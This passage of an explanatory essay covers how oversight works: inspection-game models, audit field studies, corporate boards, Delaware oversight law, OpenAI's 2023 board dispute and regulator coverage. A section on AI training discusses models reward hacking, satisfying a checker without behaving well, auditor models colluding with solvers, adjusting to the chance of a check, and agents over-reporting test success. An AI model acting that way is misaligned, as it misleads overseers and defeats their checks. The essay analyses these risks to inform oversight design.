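| Inspector recognises only half of violations | 20% | 10% |

To reduce violations in this game, the principal has to change the inspector's incentives or skill. Violations fall when checks are easier to carry out or when the inspector cares more about catching violators. When checks miss more violations, the inspector has to check more often, and firms still violate more.

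Spengler (2012) credits the paradox of penalties to Tsebelis, who in 1989 accused earlier writers of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" because they treated the risk of inspection as fixed, like the weather on Crusoe's island, when inspectors react to what people do. In Spengler's own model of bribery, the effect of heavier penalties also depends on who faces them. Heavier penalties for people who offer bribes reduce the number of offers, but officials return the favour so much more often that the number of completed corrupt deals rises. Heavier penalties for officials reduce the number of completed deals.

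Other researchers doubt that the paradox describes real enforcement. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from mainly British studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population according to how well they do, and finds that the paradox is resolved when the population is limited in size.

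Another, simpler reason to doubt the paradox is that it depends on inspectors cutting back as soon as violations become less tempting. Many inspectorates have a budget and a programme of visits for the year, so they do not inspect less when the legislature raises a fine, and Becker's calculation applies.

### Committing to an inspection rate

An inspector who can promise an inspection rate and keep to it does much better than one who decides case by case. If the inspector announces that 11% of firms will get a visit, a firm's expected gain from a violation is 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1, so every firm complies. For 1,000 firms, this takes 110 checks, ten more than the inspector made without the promise, when 50 firms violated. Penalties also matter again, because with *P* at 190 a promise of 6% would be enough.

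Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term inspector leadership for an inspector committing to a strategy. In a talk on sequential inspections, von Stengel considers someone who steals nuclear material a little at a time and profits most from the theft that completes the target amount. An inspector who commits to a strategy can keep this person from stealing as long as some inspections remain.

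The promise to check is hard to keep when it deters violations, because all 110 checks then find nothing and each still costs money. An inspector judged by the number of violations caught would look useless, and anyone trying to save money would cut the visits first. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the inspector has kept the promise. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that a random audit policy is extremely difficult to monitor, since a run of unchecked cases could be due to chance or to an auditor who has stopped working.

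An overseer can make a promise to check more credible by drawing the names in public, or by taking the decision away from whoever is tempted to save money by skipping checks. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that can't fully bind itself to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it delegates tax audits to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. For AI agents, committing to the selection is easy because a program can pick 11% of sessions for review and log each draw, but someone still has to read those sessions carefully, even after months of finding nothing.

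### Which reports to check

An overseer often receives a report before deciding whether to check it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports are worth checking. In the model, one party privately learns how much it has earned, and the other can verify the amount only by paying for an audit.

Suppose a lender finances a business that will earn either $100,000 or $40,000, and only the owner sees which. The lender wants $60,000 after a good year and will accept $30,000 after a bad one. Without checks, the owner would always report a bad year. If several payments were available without a check, the owner would pick the smallest, so every unchecked owner must pay the same amount. Owners will ask for a check only if it lets them pay less. The lender therefore checks every report of a bad year and no report of a good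 one.

This is roughly how ordinary debt works. A borrower pays a fixed sum, and nobody examines the accounts unless the borrower defaults and a costly bankruptcy begins. Insurance with a deductible works the same way, since the insurer investigates only when a customer claims a loss above a certain size.

Overseers should focus their checks on the reports that a dishonest party would want to make. Borrowers gain by exaggerating bad news, and executives with profit bonuses by exaggerating good news. An AI agent whose training rewarded it for completing tasks may report success too readily, so a claim that all tests pass may need checking more than an admission of failure.

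Townsend also showed that checking every suspicious report can be wasteful, because random checks may be enough to keep people honest. Suppose the owner loses the whole $100,000 if the lender catches a lie. After a good year, an honest owner keeps $40,000. An owner who lies keeps $70,000 if the lender does not check and nothing if the lender does. If the owner cares only about the average outcome, lying does not pay when the chance of a check is at least 3/7, or about 43%, so the lender can skip more than half of the checks.

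The lender needs even fewer checks if it rewards people whom a check shows to be honest. Suppose it charges $35,000 after an unchecked report of a bad year, but only $22,000 if a check confirms the report. A liar who escapes a check now keeps $65,000 instead of $70,000, so the lender needs to check only 5/13 of these reports, or about 38%. Honest owners still pay $30,000 on average after a bad year. The discount doesn't weaken deterrence because a liar never receives it. In models of taxation and insurance, random audits with rewards for truthful people are the best policy under very general conditions.

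### When to concentrate checks

Checks deter a firm only if its chance of being checked is high enough, so spreading them evenly can deter no one. In the earlier example, firms comply only when that chance reaches 10%. If there are 100 such firms and the inspectorate can make five visits a year, an even spread gives each firm a 5% chance of a visit. A violation is then still worth $5,000 on average, so all 100 firms violate. If the inspectorate instead announces that 45 named firms each face an 11% chance, those 45 comply and the other 55 still violate.

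*Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) models two parties and an inspector who can visit at most one of them in each period. If the inspector splits visits evenly, each party faces a 50% chance of a visit, which deters both only if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. With a smaller penalty, the inspector has to favour one party to deter anyone. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models a principal who divides money or some other good among several parties that all want as much as possible, and who can audit only a few of them. The best scheme still involves chance, combining targeted random audits with changes to how much each party receives.

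Publishing the odds of a check but keeping its timing secret usually helps. A known date matters less if the check covers everything that those being checked did beforehand and the evidence lasts. If a firm can tidy up on the morning of the visit or cheat the following week, a check on a known date deters cheating only on that day.

### The threat of an audit in Indonesian villages

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested these ideas in 608 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. A typical village had about $8,800 to spend, and the government's audit agency normally visited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

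To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig core samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing spending. Because some material is always lost in honest building, Olken also had four short test roads built to measure the loss.

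Missing spending on the roads was 27.7% in villages without the threat of an audit and 19.2% in villages with it, a fall of about 30%. The difference was 9.1 percentage points when smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls were included. For the roads alone, one way of comparing villages reduces the estimate from 8.5 points to 4.8, and an effect that small could be due to chance, but Olken puts the effect at about eight points overall.

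The threat of an audit seems to have changed behaviour by itself. Auditors visited some of the villages during construction as well as afterwards, and those villages did no measurably better than the ones still waiting for their first visit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so those audits could not have corrected anything yet.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. Punishment was still uncertain. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly faults such as missing receipts or badly kept ledgers, which could not prove theft in court. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so their main risk was public embarrassment or losing an election. Olken estimates that the audits would have cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years. This suggests that checks work best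 when combined with penalties.

Officials also stole in ways that were harder to detect. Even without the threat of an audit, they reported prices that were almost exactly right but inflated the quantities, which are harder to verify once a road is finished. In villages that expected an audit, more of the jobs went to relatives of project officials, and the auditors did not examine who got the jobs.

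### Audit lotteries in Brazil

The odds of being checked were much lower in Brazil. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how it had spent federal money. A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

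Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with others from the same lottery that had been audited before. Because the lottery chose municipalities at random, a difference in corruption should reflect the earlier audit. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, which fits the idea that deterrence affects choices more than competence.

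Mayors did not know the exact odds of an audit, since the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and they seem to have judged the risk partly from past audits. Avis and colleagues found that each extra audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% where there was a local AM radio station and by 10.4% where there was local television. They found no such effect where there was no local media, which suggests that a check deters more people if they hear about it.

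Much of the deterrent effect seems to have come from fear of legal punishment. A past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%. In Avis and colleagues' model of mayors' and voters' choices, expected legal penalties account for 72% of the fall in corruption. In their simulations, a 10% rise in these penalties would reduce corruption by 9.8%. A 10% rise in the audit probability would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Penalties matter here, unlike in the inspection game, because a lottery sets the audit rate and auditors do not cut back when mayors behave. But these estimates come from a model, and nobody has observed such a change in penalties.

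The auditors counted the corrupt acts, so mayors who had learned to hide theft better would also have appeared more honest. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. They also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year. The announcement raised the audit risk by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

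Audits may reduce corruption only temporarily when politicians can anticipate their timing. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, who found that audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption. The effect had faded by later rounds of audits.

### Random safety inspections in California

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, looked at what happens after a visit by comparing 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine and colleagues found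 no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the survival of firms.

The study is less of an experiment than its title implies. According to the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not know the full list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group from similar uninspected firms. Inspectors may have selected some of these firms and then skipped them. The department therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, though injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

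The result also mixes deterrence with repair. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw may prevent an injury even if the owner does not fear a second visit. Because the comparison is with uninspected firms, it does not capture any effect the threat of inspection had on all firms.

### Does deterrence carry over to AI?

A penalty can change an AI model during training, when developers adjust its weights to make the penalised behaviour less likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, decides which answers to challenge. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

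Their equilibrium has the same form as the one above, with an added cost *F* to the auditor for each false alarm. The solver misbehaves with probability

(*c* + *F*)/(*B* + *F*)

When *F* is zero, this reduces to *c*/*B*, as before. In the earlier example, a false-alarm cost of 4 would raise the violation rate from 5% to 21%, because the auditor would become reluctant to challenge anything. A harsher punishment for the solver again reduces auditing without reducing misbehaviour.

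Two models that learn gradually may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards. They train the solver and then the auditor under one set of rewards, measure the results on separate problems, and use those results to choose the next set from eight options. In the experiment, the solver either writes a Python program or declines to answer. The auditor then accepts the program or writes a test that it expects the program to fail. A wrong program that the auditor misses scores worst, and declining to answer scores better than a wrong attempt.

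Before training, 61.9% of the solver's outputs on the separate problems were wrong programs. After training, 28.6% were wrong programs, compared with 59.8% for the best of the main alternatives, which kept the rewards fixed. Agarwal and colleagues report the difference between those last two figures as a 52% reduction.

Part of the gain came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, a different set of coding problems, the solver produced wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, against 84% for a version trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it also solved fewer tasks than that version and scored worse on the researchers' own measure of value. The model was small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each training method only once. Coding also suits this approach unusually well because running a program against known tests shows whether it works, and there is no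 such test for a legal memo or a business plan.

The main objection is that a model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of behaving well. Training can penalise only the violations that the checker detects. As with the Big Four's falling deficiency rate, a drop in flagged outputs could mean that the model commits fewer violations or that the checker misses more of them.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this danger for a fixed checker, which they say invites reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Training the auditor alongside the solver makes a lasting blind spot less likely, although the two might learn to collude, as discussed later. Once training has ended, spot checks on a deployed model do not themselves change its weights, so they can affect its behaviour only if developers use the findings in further training or if the model takes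 the chance of a check into account when it acts.

Developers can look for this problem by measuring behaviour with a test that was not used in training. Olken's study had the same safeguard. Its engineers worked separately from the government auditors, and villagers did not hear about the core samples until the engineers arrived to dig.

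## What do company boards catch, and what do they miss?

A company board rarely has inspectors like Olken's engineers and relies mostly on what managers tell it at a handful of meetings a year. Minutes and court cases suggest that boards can notice problems that appear in their regular reports, such as worsening operating figures, but often miss problems that managers leave out.

### About 300 hours a year

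In surveys, directors of US public companies estimate that they spend roughly 240 to 320 hours a year on the job. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025), written for the National Association of Corporate Directors, reports that independent directors' time rose from less than 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade. The *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits executives and directors, gives an average of 242 hours, including travel. Another edition gives 321, but from only 95 directors.

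Spencer Stuart (2025) counted an average of 7.1 board meetings a year at the largest companies, those in the S&P 500 share index, down from 8.1 ten years earlier. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts, met an average of 8.1 times. The average board had about nine independent directors, who do not work for the company. At 300 hours each, they work about 2,800 hours a year in total, which is less than one and a half full-time jobs, and they spend much of that time reading the same papers.

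Most of the figures on the length of board papers come from Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing them and so has an interest in the problem. Its *Effective board reporting* puts the average board pack at 220 pages, 27% more than in 2019. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025), also from Board Intelligence, gives an average of 294 pages for companies with a turnover above £500 million. It estimates that a director can read up to 30 pages an hour and spends three to four hours on each pack. At 30 pages an hour, that is enough time for 90 to 120 of the 294 pages.

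Managers put far more work into board papers than directors do. The average organisation spends £2.4 million a year on writing them and £381,000 on reading them, according to Board Intelligence's *Board & Management Papers*.

Many companies are trying to shorten the packs. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) reports a survey by the Society for Corporate Governance in which half of organisations had heard from directors that board materials were too long. Many companies now add executive summaries of a page or two, which save time but give more influence to whoever decides what goes in them. Corporate secretaries, who organise the board's work, have similar influence over the agenda. One told the researchers that "nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there".

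In the 2024 Spencer Stuart survey, 74% of directors said they had enough time in meetings to cover the relevant topics. But in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 US directors, 81% said their board could challenge management more effectively on strategy.

### What the minutes show

Board meetings are private, so researchers usually have to infer what happens in them from public events such as the departure of a chief executive. For *What do boards really do*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

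| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The issue concerned supervision, such as approving accounts | 67% of issues |
| The board asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |
| Managers offered the board more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| The board voted at least partly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
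| Directors did not all vote the same way | 3.3% of decisions |

Boards opposed the chief executive outright in only 0.9% of decisions and partly in another 1.5%. They opposed the chief executive less often on business matters, in about 1% of decisions. More than half of the items were updates that required no decision. In one case, a chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

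In 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or did not vote with the chief executive at least once. A low rate of opposition is also hard to interpret, because the minutes would look much the same whether managers dropped proposals they expected the board to reject or directors knew too little to object. In the first case, the board has influence that never appears in a vote.

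Sometimes directors saw a problem and did not act on it. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each thought their company's proposed annual budget was much too high. One board told the chief executive to make large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget unchanged.

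Another board caught a failing chief executive, but slowly. The chief executive was young, and was good at launching projects but poor at running the company from day to day. The chief executive reported steadily worse operating figures to the board, then stopped reporting them. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that they needed someone else, and some of them told the chief executive, who found another job. The public announcement only thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution. Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so that year. At least two of those departures looked voluntary from outside although the board had forced them, so public records understate how often boards act.

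The sample is small and unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned a flat fee of $185 to $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. The minutes also leave out private conversations, where a chief executive might learn of the board's doubts and withdraw a plan. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the results probably apply more widely, because in earlier interviews directors of large US companies described a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

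### Why a tougher board may be told less

Adams and Ferreira (2005) explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* how appointing directors who are more willing to challenge management can backfire. Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and they need information from them to do either. A chief executive who discloses more gets better advice but also gives the board more grounds to intervene.

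In their model, a company has to choose one project. The chief executive knows which projects are feasible. The directors have expertise that would help to identify the best of them, but they can't use it until they know what is feasible. The chief executive would choose a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in control. Events then unfold in three steps:

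1. The chief executive decides whether to tell the board which projects are feasible.
2. The board decides how closely to monitor, which determines its chance of taking control of the decision. Monitoring is costly for directors, but less so for independent ones, whose careers don't depend on the chief executive.
3. If the board takes control, it chooses the project. If not, it gives advice and the chief executive chooses.

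The chief executive's uncertainty about which project is best, measured as a variance, is *V*₀ without useful advice and falls to *V*₁ with good advice. The gap between the project the chief executive prefers and the one that is best for shareholders is *g*. An informed board that takes control removes both the remaining uncertainty and the chief executive's bias, so shareholders gain *V*₁ + *g*². An uninformed board would have to guess, so it removes only the bias and shareholders gain *g*².

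Adams and Ferreira assume a cost of monitoring under which the board's chance of taking control equals this gain multiplied by *I*, the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. Disclosure therefore raises that chance by *I* · *V*₁. If control is worth *b* to the chief executive, disclosure pays when

*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≥ *I* · *V*₁ · (*b* − *V*₁)

The left side is the benefit of better advice. The right side is the extra chance of losing control, multiplied by the chief executive's net loss if that happens. That loss is slightly less than *b*, because even a chief executive who loses control prefers an informed decision to a guess.

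Suppose good advice is worth $300,000 to the chief executive and losing control has a net cost of $2 million. With a fully independent board, disclosure raises the chance of losing control by 30 percentage points. The expected cost is $600,000, so the chief executive keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the chance rises by 15 points and the expected cost falls to $300,000, which makes disclosure just worthwhile.

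The best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive values control. If control matters little, they should choose a fully independent board, which will hear everything anyway. If it matters more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough for the chief executive to be open with it. If it matters a great deal, a board that friendly would barely monitor, and shareholders may prefer a fully independent one even though the chief executive will sometimes withhold information from it. That choice makes sense only if the board has a reasonable chance of learning the facts without the chief executive's help.

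The argument assumes that directors can't simply punish a chief executive for withholding information, because they often don't know what they should have been told. It also assumes that the chief executive controls most of the company's private information. A board with its own sources could be tough and lose less. Adams and Ferreira also find that the conflict between advising and supervising disappears if separate boards do the two jobs, a division they relate to the two-board systems of countries such as Germany.

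Some evidence from directors fits the model. In 2005 Adams surveyed all 1,796 directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies who lived in Sweden, and received 628 replies. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, reports that directors who often advised the chief executive felt better informed and participated more actively in discussions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. Directors who were friends with the chief executive tended to see their role as advisory.

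These answers can't show that tough monitoring causes managers to withhold information. Directors who know less about the business may simply offer less advice. On average, directors agreed that management gave them enough information, but they may not know when managers have hidden something from them.

### The case for independent directors

Share prices give some support to the opposite view, that independent directors are worth having even if managers are less open with them. A study by Nguyen and Nielsen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, found that a company's share price fell by 0.85% on average when a US director died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. A comparison of 30 people who were independent on some boards and insiders on others valued having such a person as an outsider at about 5% of the share price. That effect is surprisingly large and comes from a very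 small group. It also reflects what investors believed the directors were worth, not what the directors had caught.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the value of outsiders depends on how much they can find out. Adams cites a finding by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas that performance worsened when companies added outsiders where information was hard to obtain. Adams also cites Schmidt's finding that, among companies with a strong need for advice, those whose directors had social ties to the chief executive earned better returns on takeovers. Where outsiders can easily learn the facts, there is less reason to accept a friendly board.

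### Directors with too much else to do

Directors who sit on several boards have less time for each. The harm is hard to measure by comparing busy directors with others, because good directors attract more offers and struggling companies may have trouble recruiting them. So researchers have looked for events outside the company that suddenly take up a director's time.

*Distracted directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) used the deaths of directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies between 1988 and 2007 to study what happens when board members have less time. Suppose a director sits on the boards of two companies and a colleague at one of them dies. The director may now have more to do there and less time for the other company, although nothing about the other company has changed. According to a summary by CFA Institute (2015), the study compared cases where the shared director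 sat on a compensation or nominating committee, and so faced extra work, with cases where the director did not. Share prices at the other company reacted badly only in the first group. Because both groups had lost a colleague, grief or a general loss of talent can't easily account for the difference.

*Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) studied what happens when directors have fewer boards to serve on. When one company takes over another, the target's board often disappears, which gives its directors more time for their other boards. Profitability and market value relative to book value rose at those other companies, and the directors became more likely to join board committees.

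*How Valuable Are Independent Directors* (Masulis and Zhang, 2019) examined a wider range of distractions, including serious illness, a major national award and trouble at another company where the director served. Companies with more distracted independent directors had lower market values, weaker operating performance, less profitable takeovers and poorer accounting quality. The effects were stronger when the distracted directors had important monitoring roles. This is some of the better evidence that independent directors' attention matters, though trouble at another company, such as a financial crisis, could reflect problems that the two companies share.

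Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director attention and firm value*, tried to rule this out by studying shocks in unrelated industries where directors held other board seats. They also excluded shocks from the industries of the company's suppliers and customers. Distracted directors attended significantly fewer meetings, and their companies lost value. Managers of these companies also became less active. The harm from weak oversight here was that managers failed to make changes, which an inspector looking for misconduct would not count as a violation.

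Shareholders can be distracted too. Liu, Low and colleagues (2020) found that large investors were less likely to vote against ineffective directors when events elsewhere in their portfolios distracted them. Independent directors then had less reason to monitor, and boards performed worse.

Other researchers think busy directors can be worth having despite their limited time. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan found in 2013 that busy boards added value at companies that had recently gone public, where directors' experience and contacts are especially useful. *Board characteristics and firm resilience* describes monitoring and advice as competing for a director's time. A well-connected director with five board seats may give excellent advice and still be a poor monitor. The studies of sudden shocks mainly examine what happens when such a director's attention falls. They do not show that the company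 would have done better to appoint someone less experienced.

### The legal minimum in Delaware

Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are legally based, require directors to do far less than catch every serious problem. The main ruling, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing.

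Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting information to them. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the standard and said that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring red flags. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

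For more than 20 years after Caremark, judges dismissed most such claims early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

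The shareholder who sued had used a legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes. According to the complaint, managers had received several years of reports about contamination and poor hygiene, but the minutes showed no sign that they had passed the worst of them to the board. Managers had given directors some favourable news about safety. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it.

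Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations, that inspectors visited its plants and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court said that none of this amounted to a system for keeping the board informed about food safety. For a company that made only ice cream, safety was "mission critical", and the board had to make a good faith effort to monitor it. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

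Later rulings have applied both parts of the test. In 2019 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company with one especially promising cancer drug. The board received reports but allegedly ignored signs in them that managers were inflating the drug's trial results by breaking the trial's rules. In 2021 the court let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX's safety.

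The standard is still hard for shareholders to meet. In 2022 the court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for roughly two years before the attack. The judge thought the reporting was poor, but the board had made committees responsible for it, and the complaint did not show bad faith.

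Delaware law treats the three chances that oversight depends on differently. It requires directors to try to cover the most important risks and forbids them to ignore a danger once they have recognised it, but it is much less specific about how good they must be at recognising one. A board can meet the standard by scheduling a safety report every quarter, even if managers write the report and directors have ten minutes to discuss it. The Court of Chancery partly addressed this dependence on managers in a 2023 case about McDonald's, when it held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes reporting red flags upwards.

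### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. In a public statement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors.

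Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Each incident might have an innocent explanation, she said, but together they had left the directors unable to believe what Altman told them.

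Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, rejected these claims in *The Economist*. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in their own dealings with him. OpenAI said Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did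 not publish the full report, and the summary doesn't settle whether Altman had misled the board.

The argument over ChatGPT's release shows how hard such disputes can be to resolve. Managers who expected a minor research release could honestly have thought it was not worth the board's time, while directors who later saw it become one of the fastest-growing products in history could reasonably feel they should have known about it.

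The directors had sources other than Altman, but these were also insiders. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

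WilmerHale criticised the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. To check the accusations properly, they would have had to question managers who worked for Altman, any of whom might have told him.

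## What do regulators catch, and who tells them?

Unlike most boards, regulators employ their own inspectors, but they have so few that a typical firm can go decades without a visit. They catch many of the violations they do because someone, such as an injured worker or an employee who has seen the accounts, told them where to look.

### How long a firm waits for a check

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, audited 0.36% of individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023, or about 1 in 280, according to Big Ideas for Small Business. The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives higher rates for the rich, with audits of 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more and 0.9% of those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million for 2021 returns. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer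 audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year than in the year before.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects US workplaces, and many states run their own inspection programmes under its supervision. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports 30,283 federal and 38,335 state inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. OSHA has jurisdiction over roughly 8 million worksites, according to *OSHA faces persistent inspector staffing challenges* (Esola, 2026). If that number includes the sites that states inspect, there was one inspection for every 117 worksites in 2025. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, estimates that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. OSHA's target for the 2026 fiscal year is 20,855 federal inspections, 31% fewer than in 2025.

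The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined 14% of investment advisers in the 2024 fiscal year and expected to examine 11% in 2026, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). Scrutiny may decline more than those figures suggest. Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, expect more examinations in which SEC staff stay in their offices and look at a few specific issues. Such an examination counts the same in the statistics as a full visit.

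Low inspection coverage is partly a political choice. US law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*.

| Who faces the check | Checks in a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxpayers | 0.36% of returns | 280 years |
| Taxpayers with incomes of $10 million or more | 6.6% of returns | 15 years |
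| Workplaces, federal and state inspections combined | 0.9 per 100 worksites | 117 years |
| Investment advisers | 14% of advisers | 7 years |
| Underground mines | At least 4 per mine | 3 months or less |

Inspection rates vary widely around these averages, because regulators target firms they consider risky and may visit some repeatedly. About half of OSHA's inspections are in construction, for example. But for a firm that inspectors have no particular reason to visit, the chance of an inspection is usually too small to deter much. In the earlier example, a firm skipped a safety repair unless its chance of getting caught was at least 10%. At one inspection a year for every 117 worksites, that chance is below 1% even if the inspector recognises every violation. If the firm leaves the machine unrepaired for ten years, the chance rises to about 8%.

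### Facts that the taxpayer does not control

The IRS makes up for its thin audit coverage with reports from third parties. Employers report the wages they paid, and banks report the interest they paid. Software compares these reports with each person's tax return, and the agency contacts the taxpayer if the figures don't match. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS closed 987,460 cases this way, about twice the number of audits it closed (497,621). The matching cases produced about $6,000 each in additional assessments, compared with about $54,000 in recommended additional tax per audit. Audits therefore remain the better tool for large and complicated returns.

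This method saves time and makes the overseer less dependent on the party being overseen. A worker who knows that the employer has already reported a salary gains nothing by leaving it off the return. The IRS estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as much of what small businesses take in cash.

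Few regulators routinely receive the information they need from third parties. OSHA, for example, gets no yearly report of which factories have unguarded machines, so it has to inspect workplaces or wait for someone to complain.

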